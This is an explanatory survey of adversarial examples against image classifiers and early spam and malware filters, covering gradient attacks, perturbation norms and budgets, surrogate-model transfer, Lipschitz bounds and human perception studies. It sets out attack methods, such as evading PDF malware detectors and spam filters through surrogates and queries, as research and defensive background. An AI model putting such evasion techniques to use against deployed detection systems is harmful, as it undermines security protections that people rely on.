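# Adversarial examples and transferability: small input perturbations, surrogate-model attacks, defences and slowdown

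## Classifiers, input gradients and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model errs on it while a person would not. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a program that had recognised the object now misidentifies it, often with high confidence. The same alteration frequently fools other models too, which researchers call transferability. This is a large part of why the subject matters to security, because someone with no access to a company's system can compute an alteration on their own model and then try it on the company's. Much of the research since 2013 has gone into defences and into attacks that break them. A newer branch uses the same kind of small alterations to slow models down instead of causing errors.

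### From pixels to probabilities

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, x, and returns a probability for each class. The list has one brightness value per pixel, or three (red, green and blue) if the image is in colour. The classifier's output also depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and these attacks don't change them.

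Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

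The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest.

Training also requires a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the correct class and p_y is the probability the classifier gives it. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5, and 4.6 when p_y is 0.01.

### One loss, two gradients

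A gradient is a list of slopes showing how fast a quantity rises or falls as each of several numbers changes. Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can give the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the early attacks as using the gradients that would ordinarily update the network to update the input instead.

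A two-pixel example shows the difference. Suppose an image counts as "lit" when its left pixel, x₁, is brighter than 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and as "dark" otherwise. The right pixel, x₂, does not affect the label. Suppose training has produced a flawed classifier whose logit for "lit" is 4x₁ − 3x₂ and whose logit for "dark" is always 1. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the logits are 1.2 and 1, so softmax gives "lit" a probability of 0.55. The classifier's answer is correct, with a loss of 0.60.

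The slopes of the loss with respect to the two weights, 4 and −3, are −0.27 and −0.18. Raising either weight would lower the loss, so a training step of size 1 changes them to 4.27 and −2.82, and the probability of "lit" rises to 0.61. The slopes with respect to the two pixels are −1.80 and +1.35, so an attacker raises the loss by darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one. Shifting each by 0.05 gives (0.55, 0.45). The probability of "lit" falls to 0.46 and the classifier outputs "dark", although the left pixel is still brighter than 0.5. Darkening the left pixel alone would have produced only a tie, so the change to the right pixel, which should be irrelevant, determines the output.

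In this example the logits are linear in the pixels, so the best direction never changes. In a deep network the slopes change as the input moves, so a gradient is reliable only near the input where it was computed. Papernot and colleagues illustrated this with a network of two inputs and two hidden units trained to compute logical AND. They plotted the slope of its output with respect to the second input, which made the boundary between outputs 0 and 1 easy to see, and crafted an adversarial input by changing only that input.

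### Measuring a perturbation

The difference between the altered input and the original, r = x′ − x, is the perturbation. Researchers measure its size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Take four pixels and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0):

| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.04 |
| L₂ | ordinary straight-line distance: the root of the summed squares | 0.05 |
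| L₁ | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 |
| L₀ | the number of pixels changed | 2 |

L₀ is a count and not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a separate attack for each of L₀, L₂ and L∞ because earlier papers had used different norms. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L₁ limit tends to produce large changes to a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, compare to salt-and-pepper noise. Figures measured under different norms are not comparable. For example, changing all 784 pixels of a small grey image by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1, an L₂ size of 2.8 and an L₁ size of 78.4.

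The budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. With the L∞ norm, an ε of 0.05 means that no pixel may change by more than 0.05. Some attacks don't start from a budget. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation routine, L-BFGS, to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest perturbation measures how sensitive a model is, whereas a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. They recommend repeating such a test at growing budgets and plotting accuracy against budget, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean inputs can be less accurate under attack.

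Papers state epsilon (ε) on two different scales, which often causes confusion. Digital images commonly store each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide these values by 255 and work between 0 and 1, where one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) always states ε on the 0-to-255 scale, and its main tests use values from 2 to 16, or 0.008 to 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ε of 0.3 is a change of about 76 levels on the 0-to-1 scale, but on the 0-to-255 scale it is less than one level and disappears when the computer rounds the image for storage. Some networks also rescale their inputs internally. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an ε of 0.007 for one famous image, which equals one 8-bit level on that network's own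 input scale.

Whether a budget is small also depends on the images, and three collections recur throughout the literature. MNIST holds handwritten digits as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds small colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds large photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 set aside for validation. Researchers often report "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses. MNIST images are close to pure black and white, so Goodfellow and colleagues could allow an ε of 0.25 and still expect a person to read the digits easily.

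### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as making the classifier label a stop sign as a particular speed-limit sign. An untargeted attacker uses the gradient to increase the loss for the true class, while a targeted attacker uses it to decrease the loss for the chosen class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target class, the easiest one and the hardest one. In older security literature, "targeted" often describes which inputs or users the attacker is after, so Biggio and Roli use "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead of "targeted" and "untargeted" to avoid confusion.

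Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's full design and weights and can compute its gradients directly. This is the worst case for the defender, and Carlini and Wagner also call it realistic, because earlier work had shown that an attacker can train a substitute for a hidden model and transfer attacks from it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reserve the term for attackers who can observe the victim's outputs, but many authors also use it for attackers who send no queries. Papernot and colleagues describe several intermediate cases, including an attacker who has data like the victim's training data but does not know its architecture.

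The term "black-box" can make attackers sound more ignorant than they are. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking a network that classifies pictures of animals knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

All of these attacks happen at test time, after training is over. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead adds bad examples to the training data. For instance, someone can send a spam filter junk mail full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to block legitimate messages. Biggio and Roli arrange both kinds of attack in a grid by the harm they do. The grid includes test-time attacks that evade a system or extract private information, but its space for test-time attacks that disrupt normal service, where slowdown attacks belong, is empty.

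### Spam, malware and the first surrogates

This field began around 2004 with work on spam filters, although Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date it from 2014. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and looks for the change with the lowest penalty that gets it through. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence of each word for or against spam, so the spammer's best plan was to add the words that counted most strongly as legitimate. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before any attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. A version of the filter that expected this plan missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. That defence assumed that each side knew the other's penalties and that the spammer also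 knew the filter. In a further experiment with repeated rounds, the spammer no longer had the filter itself. In each round it trained a naive Bayes copy on the real filter's outputs and planned against the copy. The copy was what is now called a surrogate model, though Dalvi and colleagues introduced it to simplify the simulation.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers do not have the filter, so their attacker could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They proved that for linear classifiers, which weigh and add up their inputs, such an attacker can come close to the smallest change that evades the filter, using a manageable number of queries. When features record only whether a word is present and every word change counts equally, "close" means at most twice the minimum. They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000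 Hotmail messages. It typically needed to change 23 words to evade a naive Bayes filter and 10 to evade a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear. The attack was conspicuous, with a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, though limiting the search to 1,000 common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000. It failed to get started in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

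*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also by Lowd and Meek, compared spammers who could send test messages to the filter with spammers who could not. With test messages, spammers got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words. Without feedback they needed up to 150, choosing words that were common in public text such as news articles and rare in an archive of spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam.

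All of this concerned simple classifiers. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier work on evasion had left out neural networks and the more flexible support vector machines, a standard classifier of the time. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models were safe. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their strongest evasion got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past such a model, and they credited its nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli give a simpler explanation, that the attack suited linear classifiers and nobody had yet designed one for nonlinear models.

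Šrndić and Laskov then joined Biggio, Corona and others on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Their attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score step by step, and moved the input back to the edge of the budget whenever it strayed beyond. It could make a linear support vector machine classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, under an L₁ budget of 5,000 grey levels spread over the whole image. The main test was on malicious PDFs, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past the linear model. Attacks computed on a surrogate of the same type, trained on only 100 files labelled by the victim, succeeded nearly as often as those with full knowledge of the victim.

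Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these tests because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. The attack succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards typical legitimate ones. This is an early example of what later authors call gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although inputs that fool it are close by.

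By the end of 2013, the field already had budgets, gradient attacks on nonlinear models, query-only attackers and surrogates. Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject while trying to understand what deep image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost invisible, whereas a spammer can add words in plain sight as long as the message still sells the product. The same altered images often fooled networks with different numbers of layers and networks that shared no training data with the first, so transfer extended well beyond surrogates of the same type. Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs "adversarial examples". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions,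 and used this idea to compute a perturbation from a single gradient.

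## The first adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 21 December 2013. The first part examined the units inside image networks and found that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single ones. The second part, on blind spots, had the lasting influence. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper a runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

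### The closest image with a chosen label

Take an image x and a label l that the classifier does not give it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every value between black and white, so the result is still an image. The solution is the closest image that the classifier labels l.

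A label jumps from one value to another, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the classifier gives l a high probability, and the constant c sets the weight on distance. Carlini and Wagner restate the method with the distance squared, which is easy to follow on the two-pixel classifier from the previous section. The image (0.6, 0.4) had logits of 1.2 for "lit" and 1 for "dark". Moving in the most effective direction closes this gap of 0.2 at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary with "dark" is 0.04 away, at (0.568, 0.424). With c = 100, the penalised problem has its minimum at a distance of 0.013, where the classifier still outputs "lit". With c = 10 the minimum is at 0.105, which is "dark" but further away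 than necessary. With c = 31.25 it is exactly on the boundary.

The right constant in this form is therefore the largest one that still changes the label. The paper specifies the smallest, which cannot be meant literally, because a tiny c gives distance almost no weight. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) moved the constant to the loss term, where the smallest value that works is the right choice. They double the constant until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly try the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that succeeded.

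For each value of the constant, the attack runs box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses its last few steps to estimate the function's curvature and choose the next step. The box constraint keeps each pixel in range. Methods like L-BFGS are awkward for training networks with hundreds of millions of weights, but an attack adjusts only the pixel values. An MNIST digit has 784 of these, and an input to OverFeat, the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, has 146,523.

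If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the penalty method finds the closest image, as in the two-pixel case. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search can end at a more distant image. The distances that Szegedy and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on the distance to the closest adversarial example.

### Ostriches and digits

With this attack, Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified each one as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images, measured as the root mean squared change per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.0065, so the typical change was less than two of the 256 brightness levels. They also trained a car detector on the last layer of QuocNet, a network of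 about a billion weights trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. Small perturbations made the detector miss cars it had recognised.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports how much distortion it took to reduce the accuracy of several MNIST models on their training images to zero. Some of these models were linear, and some had stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

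| MNIST model | Test error before attack | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) | 1.9% | 0.086 |

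A distortion of 0.06 over 784 pixels is an L₂ distance of about 1.7. The two ordinary networks were far more accurate than the linear classifier with weak weight decay, but about as easy to fool. Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, but the resulting classifier misclassified one in five unaltered digits.

Random noise did much less damage. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently by a random amount, whose typical size is the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial distortion, it caused no errors on the training digits for the two ordinary networks. At 0.3, it caused errors on 4% to 5% of them. At 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

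Szegedy and colleagues also reported that adding adversarial examples to the training data lowered test error on MNIST. This finding and the examples' transfer between networks each led to a separate line of research.

### Smoothness and "pockets"

Researchers had believed that deep networks could generalise far from their training data. A network might recognise an object from a new viewpoint, for example, even though the new picture is far from every training picture when compared pixel by pixel. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this belief assumed the network would also give the right class a high probability for images very close to a training image. Many older methods rely on the same smoothness assumption, which is reasonable for pictures because a tiny change does not alter the object shown. Their attack showed that deep networks violate this assumption around practically every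 image tested.

These networks rarely failed on the test images themselves, which was puzzling because a network that fails so close to every test image ought to fail on some of them too. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs form "pockets" of extremely low probability, which a test set almost never hits, but which are dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies near almost every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier that is meant to sort numbers into positive and negative, and that gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, yet there is a rational number as close as you like to every test point. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training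 would produce such a rule. Szegedy and colleagues had not explained this, and had said that they lacked a deep understanding of how often adversarial inputs occur.

Taken literally, the analogy cannot hold for a real network. Its logits vary continuously with the input, so if the wrong class leads by any margin at one point, it also leads throughout some small ball around that point. Tabacof and Valle tested how large these regions are by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images per model, with 100 noisy copies at each noise level, and counting how many kept the wrong label. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before the images left the adversarial regions completely. The regions around the unaltered images were more stable still, but the adversarial images were clearly not isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues had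 already rejected the pockets idea on other grounds, as part of their linear explanation.

### What a Lipschitz bound can prove

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the weights. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The usual nonlinear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases distances, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. The product of the layer constants is therefore an upper bound on the constant of the whole network.

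They calculated 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product is 792,792, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own constants.

To see what such a number is worth, let m be the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. Changing the classifier's answer means closing this gap, and the shortest way to do so lowers one logit by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which moves the output a distance of m/√2. The output moves at most L times as far as the input. It follows that no perturbation with an L₂ size below

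m / (√2 · L)

can change the answer, a result that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove for other norms as well. With L = 792,792 and a generous gap of 10, the guaranteed radius is about 0.000009. The smallest change anyone can make to a stored 8-bit image, one level in one colour of one pixel, has a size of 0.0039, more than 400 times as large. The guarantee is true and covers no actual altered image.

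A large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, either, because it multiplies the layers' worst cases, which may never occur together. Suppose one layer stretches its first input by 10 and shrinks its second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every distance unchanged. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how far the bound exceeds the true constant on small networks with two inputs, where a grid search gives a close estimate. With four layers the product was 33 and the search gave 6.6; with ten layers the figures were 19,248 and 17. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For a differently trained AlexNet their product was 36 million, and a sharper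 method reduced it only to 5.5 million. They left open how far above the true value that was.

Szegedy and colleagues write that small bounds on L rule out adversarial examples, though large bounds do not imply that they exist. But the bound has to be small relative to the gap m. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 divides both L and m by 1,000, so the guaranteed radius stays the same.

They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and this became a field of its own. Luo and colleagues describe networks whose layers have constants held at or near 1, along with training methods that also widen the gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, explains that such a network gives its guarantee in a single pass. These networks have long been criticised for poor accuracy on large collections such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes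 versions with billions of weights. They beat earlier ones on ImageNet by 8% at an L₂ budget of 1 and by 3% at 36/255, counting only images that the network both classifies correctly and can guarantee.

### Noise, ordinary errors and rubbish

The MNIST figures suggest that adversarial perturbations differ from noise because direction matters far more than size. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) quantifies this. If the boundary between classes is nearly flat, a step in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial step to cross it, where d is the number of pixel values. For MNIST the factor is 28, so a distortion of 0.06 in the worst direction corresponds to roughly 1.7 in a random one. This is the same order of magnitude as the noise that spoiled half the digits, which had a standard deviation of 1.

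Errors on randomly noisy images and adversarial examples are nevertheless related. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated that if a linear model misclassifies 1% of copies of an image under noise of standard deviation 0.1, it must make an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Real networks came close to this relation. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies, at a typical distance of 31.4, were classified as a miniature poodle. By the linear formula, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and a gradient attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024. On this evidence, adversarial examples are the nearest part of a large region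 of errors that random noise also reaches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lie in rare pockets.

Ordinary test errors differ from adversarial examples because nobody designs them, and they are often understandable. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial visual task where the true boundary between classes was known. With practically unlimited training data, the remaining test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only images that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary errors.

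In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues also discuss mistakes on "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would put in none of the available classes, such as pure static shown to a digit classifier. Unlike an adversarial example, a rubbish input has no correct label, so the model should have low confidence in every class. It also needs no original image, so no limit on perturbation size applies.

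"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of MNIST classifiers on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, counting an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre, made none. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false digits as 5 and none as 8. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 classified about half of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes. Adding a single gradient step to the noise produced a confident "aeroplane" about a quarter of the time.

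Training could remove the network's errors on plain noise without harming its accuracy on real digits, but the retrained network still failed when Goodfellow and colleagues added a gradient step to the noise.

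## When a perturbation counts as imperceptible

Papers on adversarial examples often describe their perturbations as "human-imperceptible", usually because the perturbations have a small norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reviewed 32 papers and found that 27, each cited more than 100 times, measured perturbations with pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

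### One brightness level, and budgets above it

One perturbation budget can be set from the precision of the input, without experiments on people. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. They argued that, when the classes are well separated, a classifier should therefore give the same answer for any perturbation smaller than this at every pixel.

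The perturbation in the best-known image from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a panda that the network GoogLeNet misclassified after the attack, is right at this limit. The argument does not apply to the larger perturbations that most later work allows.

| Where researchers use it | Budget (L∞) | Brightness levels out of 255 | Can a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panda photograph | 0.007 on the network's own scale | 1 | No |
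| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | Sometimes, if looking for it |
| Many transfer studies | 16/255 | 16 | Often, depending on the attack |
| MNIST | 0.25 to 0.3 | 64 to 76 | Yes, though the digit is usually still legible |

The two middle rows are based on tests with photographs larger than CIFAR-10's images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text, mixed 25 perturbed pictures with 25 clean ones and asked people to label each. They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean pictures at 8/255, so some of the 27.4% were probably guesses. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers picked out the face photograph perturbed at 4/255 only 35% of the time, no better than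 guessing.

Two perturbations with the same ε can look quite different. In a second test in the 2026 paper, ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and were asked to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were perturbed, so the test ranks the attacks but doesn't measure what share of the pictures would go unnoticed.

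Goodfellow and colleagues defended their ε of 0.25 on MNIST by arguing that each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink". Ink can fade from 1 to 0.75 and blank paper can darken from 0 to 0.25, and the two are still easy to tell apart. Nobody claimed that these changes were invisible, so this is a different standard from the one in the precision argument.

### Where the norm and the eye disagree

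A norm is an imperfect stand-in for perception. Two images can look similar even when the distance between them is large, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that they look similar. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) distinguish these two problems in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

Two images can look alike and still be far apart in L∞ distance, for example when one is the other moved sideways by one pixel. If a row of four pixels with a sharp edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, shifts to 0, 0, 0, 1, the third pixel changes from white to black, which is the largest L∞ distance possible. Sharif and colleagues measured the distances for two CIFAR-10 thumbnails, a dog and a horse, after slight rotation and shifting. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and at least one changed by 0.87 or more.

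Classifiers handle such changes badly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested each picture under 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. When a picture counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every combination, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A 30-degree tilt is easy to notice, but few people would stop recognising the object. An MNIST model trained to withstand L∞ perturbations did worse than an ordinary one, with an accuracy of 1%. Shifts alone, of at most three pixels, cut its accuracy to 34%, against 90% for the ordinary model.

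A perturbation can meet an L₀ budget and still be as visible as a bright sticker, because the budget limits how many pixels change but not by how much. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed such a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. The classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Anyone can see the sticker, though a passer-by might take it for art. Patches can also be made hard to notice. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of clean and patched images, and they identified its patches 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for an earlier method.

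Small perturbations can also change what a picture shows. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked separate groups to name the digit or object in original and altered images. When the researchers changed about 4% of a digit's pixels to mislead both people and the network, participants named the original digit only 3% of the time.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how this affects the usual way of scoring defences. For each MNIST digit, their program searched for the nearest example of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation budget allowed. Forty people then labelled the altered images. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

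| L∞ budget | How the images were made | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | By program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand, in an image editor | 26% |
| 0.4 | By program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand, in an image editor | 88% |

The "ink or no ink" argument therefore holds for most perturbations at 0.3, but not all. A model that never changes its answer within the budget misclassifies the digits that people relabelled. One published defence had a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation up to 0.4 could change its correct answer. On the hand-made images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even on images that now showed a different digit.

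Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency at smaller budgets. Even models trained to resist perturbations below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network. MNIST is unusually easy to attack this way, because its images are simple and the budgets used on it are large. For photographs, they cite earlier work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

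### Measures built to match human vision

Other measures might work better than pixel norms, and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the usual candidates. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, so it is the L₂ norm in another form and has the same faults. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a trained neural network's internal responses to the two images, and a lower value means a closer match.

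These measures distinguish between common perturbation budgets. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of perturbed pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. Its documentation does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance on such measures does not show that people would fail to notice the change.

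Another problem with LPIPS is that it is itself a neural network and can be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes a 2020 defence that uses LPIPS instead of a norm to set the attacker's budget, and shows that changes people cannot see can reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. *R-LPIPS* (2023) finds perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel that produce a large LPIPS distance, and proposes a hardened version of LPIPS.

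*SCOOTER* (2025), the most direct comparison with human judgement, collected people's ratings of images from six attacks that don't use a norm to limit the perturbation, such as recolouring a photograph. Of the measures compared, TOPIQ followed the ratings best, but its correlation with them was rarely above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and was close to zero for three attacks. It also gave nearly the same score to the attacks that people found least and most noticeable.

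Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a distance, anyone could classify perfectly by keeping one labelled image per class and choosing the nearest. The proof does not rule out the more modest goal of a measure that predicts only whether people notice a change.

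### Whether people are influenced too

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the perturbation changes the model's judgement but not a person's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations on ten image networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels, which is enough to notice on the screen. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut off further processing, and the viewer then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

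Any visual clutter might cause mistakes at that speed, so some pictures carried the same perturbation upside down as a control. The upside-down version hardly affected the networks. Of 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control. In another condition, the picture showed neither class, for example an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and people chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

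Five years later, many of the same researchers dropped the time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and recruited nearly 400 people online for each main experiment. In the most careful design, people saw two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they picked the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. People's choices for the same pair depended on the question, so blur or poor image quality cannot explain the result.

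The effect was small but reliable. At 2 levels, people made the choice the attack predicted 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. Over all four budgets together, people's choices were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. People made few errors when asked what a picture showed, even at 16 levels.

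Other studies disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that this agreement falls almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and possible answers. Veerabadran and colleagues note that much of this earlier work used plainly altered or synthetic pictures, so it provides little evidence about subtle perturbations.

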